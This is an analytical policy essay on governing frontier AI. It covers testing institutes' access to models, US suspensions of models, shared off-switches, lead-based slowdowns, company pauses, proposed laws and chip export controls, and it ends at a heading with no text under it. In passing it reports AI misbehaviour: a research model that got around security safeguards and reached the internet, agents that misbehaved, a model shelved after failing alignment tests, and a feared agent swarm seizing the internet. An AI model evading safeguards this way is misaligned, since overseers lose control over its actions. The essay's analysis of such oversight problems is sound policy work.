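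Governments also have other interests in the companies they test. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced the AI Security Institute's new name and an agreement with Anthropic to help the British economy grow. There is no sign that the agreement influenced any test, but it gave the government a reason not to embarrass the company.

An institute can also lose influence while its mandate stays the same. Tanner and colleagues point out that the American order of June 2026 puts the Treasury and two security agencies in charge of early access to frontier models. The standards agency that houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the main American testing body, is only consulted.

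### Depending on one country's models

In 2026 the American government twice showed that it could cut other countries off from frontier AI at short notice. First, a Commerce Department export-control directive of 12 June led Anthropic to suspend two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for everyone. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the company would need a licence to provide them to anyone abroad or to any foreigner in the United States. An official told Axios that another company claimed to have bypassed Mythos's safeguards, and that the models should stay locked until the government had strengthened its own systems.

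Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) gives a different account. The government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and contained no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that the concern was about Fable 5. It found that the technique it had seen revealed only a few minor flaws, which were already known and which other public models could also find. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

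On 26 June the government let selected American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again. It removed the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day, though access to Mythos stayed restricted. Chatham House notes that the European Union had obtained an offer of access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and lost it within days.

The second restriction affected Britain's testers. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting the AI Security Institute test it first. On 24 September it emerged that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them, as Stan (2026) describes in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. An official explained that these were "American companies". *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI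 models* (The Straits Times, 2026) relays an 11 October report that the administration had changed its mind. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days until access returned, but Mythos 5.1 had launched three weeks before the request became public.

Stan (2026) reports in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* that the British AI minister has since said the institute will keep its early access. But the institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, argues that testing should be compulsory. Britain could make testing a legal condition of selling AI there. Testing would then no longer depend on companies' goodwill, but a company might launch late in Britain or not at all, and the US government could still forbid it to share the model.

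The University of Surrey recommends that governments negotiate guarantees of access with one another, because a commercial contract does not help when the supplier's government blocks access. Many countries are also trying to build alternatives. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, counts about 135 publicly funded "sovereign AI" projects in 46 countries. An independent supplier can protect hospitals and ministries from a sudden cut-off. But most of these projects are unlikely to produce a frontier model, so they do little for an institute that tests such models.

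Relying on a single evaluator is risky even when access is secure. The non-profit METR investigated the break-in at Hugging Face and also has staff inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a blind spot at METR would probably affect several important judgements. A flaw in the Inspect software could mislead many of the institutes that use it. Shared software saves money and makes results comparable, so it is sensible to keep using it but repeat some of the most important tests with different tools and staff.

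### Protection against the institution itself

The more power an institution has, the more it needs protection against its own leaders. One safeguard is to require several keyholders to approve dangerous actions, such as copying a model off-site or starting a very large training run. Cryptographers can divide a digital key among eight people so that any five can use it together, while any four learn nothing about it from their pieces. This prevents one person from acting alone, but it works less well if all eight have the same employer, so the keyholders should come from different states or organisations.

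Shared off-switches let a minority stop the institution, but deciding how many members should be needed to use one is difficult. Suppose ten states share a switch. When a danger is real, each state independently has a 50% chance of recognising it and acting. When there is no danger, each still has a 10% chance of wanting to stop the project.

| States needed to stop the project | Chance of stopping a real danger | Chance of a needless stop |
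|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 65% |
| 3 | 95% | 7% |
| 6 | 38% | About 0.01% |

With these numbers, a majority rule usually fails when a stoppage is needed, while a single-state rule is likely to cause constant stoppages. Requiring three states looks like a good compromise only if they decide independently, which allies rarely do. A great power with two loyal client states could trigger a three-state switch whenever it liked.

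Independent auditors need their own budget, access to the logs and the right to publish. The evaluators now working inside AI companies have these only in part. A sunset clause ends the institution's powers on a fixed date unless members renew them. Renewal can become routine. Congress, for example, set parts of the Patriot Act of 2001 to expire in 2005, then made most of them permanent. Requiring a two-thirds vote would make renewal less automatic. The clause should apply to the institution's powers but not to limits on dangerous AI, because otherwise a minority could end a ban by refusing to renew it.

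A second institution can check the first if it has separate staff, money and data. The United States opened a second nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952. Scientists there and at Los Alamos have long reviewed each other's designs, but they also competed to build better bombs. A second testing body is therefore safer than a second frontier laboratory, which could restart the race that the single institution was supposed to end.

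### Multi-sovereign deterrence

One proposal combines most of these safeguards. It is based on the expectation that states will threaten to sabotage any AI project that could give a rival lasting dominance. The members of a shared institution would set it up with the means to stop a project, rather than improvise such threats.

1. Members move most frontier compute into a few monitored sites, starting with large existing data centres. Only there may anyone do AI research above a set amount of compute, and that amount falls as algorithms become more efficient.
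2. A strong executive runs the sites, like the one that ran the Coal and Steel Community. Governments check it through a council, and a parliament can dismiss it. It may use advanced AI only for narrow purposes, such as making AI safer and strengthening defences.
3. The institution punishes violations in steps. It first cuts a member off from the newest models, then from all advanced models and finally from ordinary compute. Heavier penalties need more votes.
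4. About 30% of the members can switch off the compute remotely, even if the institution objects. A large minority can also impose a pause. As a last resort, a single state could attack the sites, which would stand far from cities for this reason.
5. As trust grows, states regain control of more compute for approved uses, under quotas that take account of population and need.

This design's best feature is that it separates the power to build AI from the power to stop it. The Coal and Steel Community also shows that governments can move fast, because its institutions were working little more than two years after France proposed it in May 1950. But its six founders were all under American protection and wanted closer ties with one another. The United States and China are rivals, and they hold most of the world's frontier compute. A European founding group would have little compute to concentrate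 until at least one of them joined.

Remote off-switches would also attract hackers, who might shut down every site at once or prevent members from doing so. The last resort would be very dangerous if the sites were in a country with nuclear weapons. Under the proposal, European states would warn the great powers about such measures to push them into joining. The proposal's designer is unsure whether this would do more good than harm, which seems fair. The off-switches and the separation of powers would be useful even in an institution that states joined without threats.

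### Signs of failure

A joint laboratory is failing if its members keep their best researchers and newest chips at home, or if its leading state moves the most important work into a classified programme. The clearest warning sign in a national project is a leader who uses the project's models against domestic opponents or removes the people who could have refused to help.

If the first member to refuse an inspection still receives its chips a few months later, others will conclude that they can refuse too. Inspectors who visit only declared sites are repeating the mistake made in Iraq.

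The signs are harder to notice at a centre of expertise. The centre may receive models after their launch, stop naming them in its reports, or take longer to publish bad results about a favoured company than good ones. Some of this can have an innocent explanation, so it is worth comparing how the centre treats different companies over a year or more.

Safeguards also need testing. If nobody has tried the off-switch in an exercise, members should assume it may not work. A government can similarly test its dependence on a foreign supplier by going without the supplier's models for a day and seeing which government services stop.

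## Restraint by one company or one country

A developer can slow its own work immediately, and a government can restrain its own companies with only its parliament's approval, while a shared institution can take years to negotiate. But less careful competitors may overtake whoever holds back. How long a leader can hold back without being overtaken depends mainly on how far ahead it is.

### How much time a lead buys

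Suppose a leader is three months ahead of a follower moving at the same speed. The leader then halves its speed to give its safety researchers longer with each model. The follower closes the gap by half a month every month and draws level after six months. In that time the leader makes the progress it would normally have made in three months, so it gains three extra months for safety work.

If the leader stops completely, the follower catches up after three months, so the gain is again three months. As long as the follower keeps its pace, the leader can decide how to spread out the extra time but can't gain more time than the length of its lead.

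The result changes if the follower speeds up or slows down. Let L be the lead, r the leader's speed and f the follower's, both as fractions of normal. The follower draws level after L/(f − r) months, and the extra time is

L × (1 − r)/(f − r).

The table shows what a three-month lead can buy.

| Leader's speed | Follower's speed | Follower draws level after | Extra time for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
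| 0 | 1 | 3 months | 3 months |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6 months | 3 months |
| 0.75 | 1 | 12 months | 3 months |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 12 months | 6 months |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 4 months | 2 months |

A follower may slow to 0.75 because half of its progress came from copying the leader, for example by training on the outputs of the leader's models. The copied half slows when the leader does. The extra time is then twice the lead, whatever speed the leader chooses. If three-quarters of the follower's progress came from copying, a three-month lead would give a year of extra time. These estimates are probably too high, since the follower can go on copying what the leader has already released and may not slow until it has nearly caught up. A follower may also speed up, as in the last row, because it sees a chance to win.

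A leader can suddenly lose its lead, and the time that lead would have given it, if its models are stolen. It therefore has good reason to spend the first weeks of a slowdown protecting them. It may also want to keep part of the lead in reserve. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader takes almost no precautions if everyone knows it is only just ahead.

A single company has a smaller lead to give up than its country does. Suppose an American company is one month ahead of its nearest American competitor and three months ahead of any Chinese one. If it slows down alone, it has one month before the American competitor catches up. A rule that slowed all American companies equally would give them the full three months before a Chinese company caught up.

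### How long the American lead is

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December. He used benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. In October, the research group Epoch AI put the gap between open-weight models and the frontier in cybersecurity at six to seven months, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. A leader worried mainly about cyberattacks may therefore have six to seven months to spend, rather than three.

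Both figures compare publicly available models, so they don't measure the American lead over China's best unreleased work. Developers in both countries may have stronger models in their laboratories. Suppose the public lead is three months, the best American internal model is three months ahead of the public American models, and the best Chinese one is two months ahead of the public Chinese models. The real lead is then 3 + 3 − 2 = 4 months. If the Chinese internal model is three months ahead and the American one two, the real lead is only two months. A comparison of open-weight models would also miss China's best model if that model is closed.

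Both figures also measure how long ago the leaders reached the follower's present level, which equals the lead only if the follower takes as long as the leaders did to make the same progress. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* gives a vaguer and perhaps more sensible estimate, that China's top models are "several months or more" behind.

The American lead may be better measured in compute than in months of research. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the real American advantage is in compute, where the United States leads China by about nine to one. AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, so more compute lets a company run more AI researchers as well as more experiments. Parrack estimates that a leading American company with about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart might do research 1.9 times as fast at equal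 capability. It could then slow its research to a little over half speed and still keep up.

This argument makes the downsides of a slowdown look much smaller, but it doesn't explain why the gap between released American and Chinese models is still only a few months. Copying is one likely reason. Parrack accepts that the American lead is illusory if China can take it by stealing weights or imitating American models, and also considers that China might pool its compute while American companies keep theirs separate.

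In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks what a country must be ahead in to lead the AI race. The United States might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while China has AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* similarly describes Chinese developers competing on other kinds of progress. A government should therefore measure the lead in whatever capability it fears, such as breaking into power stations. A very long lead can also frighten a rival. Bauschard cites a warning that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it believed American companies were close to a lasting advantage.

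### What Anthropic does and what it asks of others

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has set out a plan for slowing down in two essays. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons to slow down now. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer because it increasingly helps to build its own successors. The second is that the break-in at Hugging Face showed what a swarm of agents might do. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

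He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because researchers could learn almost nothing about dangerous behaviour from models that were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own. Today's models do show such behaviour, and he argues that developers could greatly reduce the risk if they used an extra year or two to study it.

The plan has three steps. First, each frontier company gives independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. Companies in democracies then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones and check that they comply. Anthropic committed only to the first step, the only one it could carry out alone.

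In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei proposes principles for American legislation and describes what Anthropic has done voluntarily. The table separates the two.

| Subject | What Anthropic does | What it asks of others |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Gives METR staff employee-like access | A law requiring this of every frontier company |
| Using a new model to improve the next | Waits 14 days, as an experiment | A legal wait of 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could extend |
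| Training | Delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks | Government power to block training or deployment when safety has not kept up |
| Testing | Tests its own models and publishes risk reports | Mandatory risk assessments, and tests by government or licensed bodies |
| China | Nothing it could do alone | American talks with China on safety, while keeping export controls |

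No law requires Anthropic to take the measures in the middle column, and it could withdraw any of them. But some of them lose it time against competitors. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling the six-week training delay "very substantial" when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. No incident prompted the delay, and Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

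More than 100 technical employees at Anthropic moved from building more capable models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026). They are repairing vulnerabilities, cleaning up training data and setting up restricted computing clusters for sensitive models. But smaller-scale research continues, and Anthropic expects it to make up some of the delay.

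Amodei hopes that other companies will copy such measures, a process he calls the "race to the top". He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He admits that the method works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

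Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic encourages competitors to copy its safeguards but also to build superintelligence sooner, which is a bad trade-off if the safeguards are still far too weak. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei did not delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public despite his worries. The sale took place in November, less than two weeks before he announced the delay in training. Shareholders give a company one more reason to keep its restraint short, though the sale doesn't show that Amodei's worries are insincere.

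The plan also requires more time than the American lead can provide. According to Bauschard, the September essay argues that democracies can slow down only by the size of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. A three-month lead would give Amodei the extra year he wants only if three-quarters of Chinese progress came from copying. Otherwise the United States would have to lengthen its lead, for instance through chip controls, or China would have to slow down too.

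### The case for years rather than months

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, thinks a lead of this size is far too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The group doesn't believe that researchers are only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to make superintelligence safe, even if AI helps with the research. Since the United States can't hold back alone for that long, it probably needs an international agreement. The group recommends this order of steps:

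1. **Pause.** American developers stop AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that they are serious.
2. **Negotiate.** The United States tries very hard to reach an international deal to slow down.
3. **Fall back.** Only if talks fail and China's leaders seem determined to race whatever happens do American developers resume. They then go as slowly as they can without losing, while the government tries to slow China.

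*AI 2040* describes the AI Futures Project's preferred deal, in which countries would delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public, and let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier. Each side would also be able to destroy the other's compute.

Lifland also estimates how long Amodei's measures would delay AI progress. A legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Here Lifland generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. A 14-day wait, maintained throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four. The six-week delay in pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by only two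 or three days, because other research would continue, though the group suspects that its model slightly underestimates the effect.

These are medians of very wide ranges, and the model measures only the delay in capabilities. If the 100 reassigned employees prevent a theft of model weights, the six weeks will have been worth far more than three days. Still, the estimates are a reason not to count each week of postponed training as a week of extra safety.

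If the United States paused before talks began, a three-month lead would give its negotiators only three months before China drew level, assuming the Chinese programme kept its pace. Washington and Beijing spent more than three months without publishing even a definition for their incident channel. A deal to halt highly valuable AI research would be much harder to reach.

The pause could still last longer if Chinese developers depend heavily on copying. If Parrack is right about compute, the United States could also let the gap close and recover after failed talks, because it would restart with far more computing power. A government can accept a longer pause if it trusts that estimate, but will consider the same pause reckless if it expects a small lead to become permanent.

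Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it believed nobody could build AI safely. He and the AI Futures Project therefore differ mainly over how long the remaining safety research will take, which no one can currently measure. A decision-maker who can't settle that question could still adopt the waiting period now, since both sides support it, and start talks with China before the lead is gone.

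### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI paused some of its work twice in 2026 after its own systems alarmed it. On 18 August, after the Hugging Face break-in, it announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning. On 20 September, when a research model gained limited access to the internet, it paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the model had got around security safeguards. Work resumed on 1 October.

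Even if both pauses are counted as complete stoppages, they total about 25 days, a little over a quarter of a three-month lead. They show that a frontier company can stop valuable work without an order from a regulator or a promise from its competitors. They also led to lasting changes. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

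However, both pauses came after a failure, and the August measures did not prevent the September failure. A company that waits for incidents before restraining itself can respond only to dangers that appear early and leave it able to react. Anthropic's delay is better in this respect but narrower, since OpenAI stopped evaluation as well as training in September.

Parrack concludes from OpenAI's year that a steadier pace might have avoided some of the company's setbacks without slowing it down overall. Failed training runs, pauses and a cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and it had to notify more than 100 organisations that its agents had misbehaved. The conclusion is plausible for dangers that interrupt development, but it doesn't apply to a model that works well, sells well and becomes dangerous only later.

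OpenAI also shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September because it fell short in alignment tests, and released a successor in November. This kind of decision is more informative than a pause after an accident, because the company held back a nearly finished product based on its own tests. But the managers who decide whether a model has passed also want to sell it, which is one reason to want a law.

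### Restraint by law

A law can slow all of a country's AI companies at once, so that none loses ground to a domestic competitor. How much the country can slow down without falling behind foreign rivals still depends on the size of its lead.

The voluntary review system in the American executive order of June 2026 does little of this. Even a developer that submits a model can keep training and use the model internally during the review. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published that month, Amodei welcomed the order as an incremental step but asked for regulation closer to that for aviation safety. Qualified outsiders would have to test powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could then block deployment. By November, Amodei wanted the government to be able to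 block training and internal use as well, which matters because a model can speed up AI research before its release.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals that members of Congress had put forward by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

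- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer released an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm that their models do to third parties. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

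The SAFE AI Act comes closest to turning voluntary pacing into a rule, but most of its measures would take effect 18 months after passage. Even if Congress passed it immediately, they would start in mid-2028, long after the period in which Amodei fears that a swarm could take over the internet. None of the three proposals is law, and one Republican supporter is a weak basis for passing any of them.

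US states have moved faster. California, New York and Illinois have passed transparency laws for AI developers, with Anthropic's support. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all headquartered in California, so one state legislature can regulate most of the leading American companies. This is why the industry cares so much about preemption, a federal rule that would stop states from making their own laws. Amodei wants any federal law to be mainly a minimum that states may exceed, and he opposes letting companies escape liability just because they complied with it.

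The European Union has gone furthest in binding companies. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. The European Commission can fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. The rules apply to any company that offers such a model in Europe, wherever it trained the model.

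European rules can spread abroad when other governments copy them, or when a company follows them everywhere because it is cheaper to make one product. This is often called the "Brussels effect", and Chatham House finds that it has yet to appear in AI. Critics object that Europe is regulating an industry in which it has few chip factories and few frontier companies. EU members were also divided over the AI Act, with France and Germany lobbying to weaken its rules for the most general models.

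That judgement fits governments better than companies. South Korea has since adopted rules for the most powerful models, but with much smaller fines. Most major AI companies, however, have agreed to follow the EU's code of practice, which explains how to comply with the Act. If a developer tests a model for Europe and sells the same model in Brazil, the testing covers Brazilian users too. But the code is not binding, and Chatham House warns that it is vulnerable to geopolitical pressure. The Act also mostly governs models on the European market, so it does little to restrict what a company does with an unreleased model in California.

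### Restraint that invites a response

A leader can also hold back in the hope that its rival will do the same. The American psychologist Charles Osgood worked out a method for this during the Cold War, in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He called it graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction, or GRIT.

1. One side announces a series of conciliatory steps and explains their purpose.
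2. It begins with a step that the rival can see, and that is small enough not to endanger its own security if the rival exploits it.
3. It carries out each step on schedule, inviting a response without making the step depend on one.
4. If the rival responds, the next step is larger.
5. If the rival takes advantage, the first side resists just enough to restore the balance, then offers restraint again.

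President Kennedy did something similar in June 1963, when he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. The partial test ban, which had been under negotiation for years, followed within two months.

Biological weapons are a less encouraging case. In November 1969 President Nixon renounced them and ordered American stocks destroyed. The United States lost little, since it could deter an attack with nuclear weapons, and it had an interest in discouraging cheap weapons that poorer states could copy. The decision helped bring about the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which the Soviet Union signed.

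The convention had no inspections, and the Soviet government secretly expanded its own programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president acknowledged the programme only in 1992. American restraint therefore led the Soviet Union to sign the convention but not to comply with it. The decision was still reasonable, because it ended the risk of accidents in the American programme whatever the Soviet government did.

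Restraint worked much better in 1991. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove tactical ones from surface ships and attack submarines. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar measures eight days later. The two countries withdrew thousands of warheads without a treaty or formal inspections, though American officials later complained that Russia had not completed its part.

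The main difference seems to be what each government wanted. In 1991 the Soviet Union was breaking up, and both sides feared that someone might lose control of small, scattered warheads, so Moscow had its own reasons to withdraw them. In the 1970s Moscow still wanted biological weapons and could easily hide them.

AI resembles both cases. Like Bush and Gorbachev, a government that fears losing control of its own AI gains from caution even if its rival does nothing. But a training run is at least as easy to hide as a biological laboratory. A leader should therefore prefer steps that are worth taking even if the rival does not respond, and ask for a response that can be observed. Anthropic's 14-day wait would suit Osgood's method well. It is a small step that embedded evaluators could confirm, and Anthropic could offer to lengthen the wait whenever a competitor adopted the same rule.

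Beijing may not see American restraint as restraint. *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports that Chinese experts think both sides of the American debate aim to contain China's AI and preserve American dominance. State media have an interest in promoting that view, but Amodei's plan gives it some support because it combines a slowdown at home with tighter limits on China's chips. Osgood did not ask anyone to give up their means of defence, but Washington would have a better chance of a response if it said which limits it would relax in return for which Chinese actions.

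### Telling whether a rival is exploiting restraint or returning it

A leader that slows down can check whether its lead is shrinking as expected. If it has a three-month lead and runs at half speed, the lead should be down to about two months after two months. If it is only one month, the follower has sped up, copied more than expected or stolen something. The leader should look for a theft first, because speeding up would not help against a thief. A single benchmark can be misleading, so the leader should track several measures, including one of the capability that worries it most.

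Some other signs of exploitation need no benchmarks:

- A competitor praises the slowdown but moves staff and compute from safety to capabilities.
- It uses the leader's delay to win customers or recruit researchers.
- It accepts a common rule only at a level that none of its own models will reach soon.
- A rival government treats each concession as a reason to demand another and offers nothing in return.

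Praise alone is weak evidence that rivals are also holding back. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) describes how the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported Amodei's September essay within a day. They gave up almost nothing by doing so. A rival returns restraint when it gives up something valuable, such as the early release of a finished model, and lets an outsider confirm it. A Chinese developer could do this by withholding the weights of a model that was dangerously good at cyberattacks and inviting foreign scientists to check its tests.

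Timing can also be misleading evidence that one company's restraint influenced another. A company may slow down because it lacks chips or because a training run has failed, and then present the delay as caution. OpenAI's pauses followed its own incidents, so they were not a response to Anthropic. Its decision in November to admit evaluators, a month after Anthropic did, is more likely to have been one. But the White House accord had also asked for outside evaluators, so Anthropic's example may not have been decisive.

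A company or country that holds back should decide beforehand how much of its lead it is willing to lose, when to review the results and what would count as rivals reciprocating. Without such a plan, managers under commercial pressure can claim that any competitor's launch exploits the company's restraint, while supporters of the slowdown can wait indefinitely for rivals to reciprocate. If a company has lost most of the lead it was willing to give up and no rival has reciprocated, it can ask its government to impose the same limit on all companies before it abandons its own. A country has no government above it, so it has to negotiate, find another way to slow its rival or prepare for the rival to catch up.

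## Slowing rivals down

If a government can't persuade a rival to slow down, its mildest option is to refuse to sell the rival what it needs. Sabotage goes further, and bombing a data centre further still. Any of these might lengthen a lead, but a trade rule, unlike a bombing, can be reversed if it turns out to be a mistake.

### What the United States refuses to sell

In October 2022, the US Commerce Department began barring companies from selling China the most powerful AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. The rules also cover many goods that foreign companies make with American technology, so TSMC in Taiwan has to follow them. The department expanded the controls in 2023 and added high-bandwidth memory in December 2024. The Netherlands has separately kept ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines out of China since 2019.

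Since 2025 the rules have moved in both directions.

| Date | What Washington did | China's access |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for chips worldwide and controlled the weights of some closed models | Tighter on paper |
| April to August 2025 | Restricted the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened for the Chinese market, then agreed to license it | Tighter, then looser |
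| May 2025 | Announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| January 2026 | Began to consider sales of the stronger H200 case by case, instead of normally refusing them | Looser |
| November 2026 | Required licences for large-scale renting of advanced chips to Chinese companies, wherever the chips are | Tighter |

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, a seller must show that exports to China won't make American customers wait longer, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips. Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of what American customers have received. That limit grows with American demand, so China could still receive a great many chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s would give China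 more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029.

The November rule covers renting chips, which could otherwise let a Chinese company avoid the ban on buying them. The company could, for example, use chips in a Malaysian data centre over the internet. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide companies headquartered in China with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that researchers use as a yardstick, scores about 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s, which is plenty for an ordinary business but far too few to train a frontier model.

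The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American buyers. It also formally removes the AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights. The US government can still cut off access to particular models, as it did with Anthropic's in June, but its chip rules are now much more developed than its rules on models.

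### Smuggled and rented chips

Smuggling is hidden, so estimates of its scale are rough. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China. The White House has been more cautious. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper *Global Times*, reports that White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said on 29 November that Washington would tighten controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China.

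The best-known case is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024 and that Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. In November 2026 the treasury secretary complained that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict sales to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary might have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China. A strict control can therefore be weak in practice when the government enforcing it also wants good relations with the target.

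Renting may matter more than smuggling. In October, ServerNews, citing the *South China Morning Post*, put China's computing power from foreign clouds at the equivalent of one million H100s in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That forecast came before the new rule, under which data centres that already served Chinese companies on a large scale have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or stop serving them. SemiAnalysis says operators have already delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of business.

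### How far the controls have slowed China

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, owns one of the country's largest AI data centres, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated its capacity in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, written for Epoch AI. They identified the cooling units on satellite images and used the amount of heat these could remove to estimate how much power the computers could draw. They then inferred from estimates of Huawei's chip sales that about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones were running there.

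A 910C does about three-quarters of the work of an H100, so Horinger is equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If the figure for Colossus 2 is right, the interval runs from about 3% to 12%, so even a large error in the Horinger estimate would leave a wide gap. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites that are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

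The gap in chip production is also large. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, which export controls keep it from buying. Epoch AI projects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable memory and get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would match Nvidia's total but still produce only a ninth as much computing power.

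China has an advantage in electricity, which could help it narrow the gap, according to *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026). Cheap power makes it easier to use inefficient chips, but it doesn't make up for a shortage of chips.

Chinese models provide the counter-evidence. On Raschka's figures, China's best open-weight model is only about three months behind. DeepSeek said in December that Huawei's new Ascend 950 chips already handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. Running a finished model is easier than training one, because the work divides into many small jobs. But Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips are beginning to power training too. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, claims to have trained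 a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible.

The two sets of evidence are compatible. A developer with few chips at home can rent them abroad, copy the outputs of American models, or find more efficient methods. If renting and copying explain most of China's progress, the November rule and American companies' efforts to prevent copying should soon widen the gap. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could grow to nine months. If better methods explain most of the progress, the gap will barely change, and a shortage of chips may even have encouraged Chinese engineers to find those methods.

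The controls have probably limited how much computing power China has, but there is much less evidence that they have delayed its best models. Nobody can observe what China would have built without them. American companies also outspend Chinese ones, which would have left a gap between the two countries' models even without the controls.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

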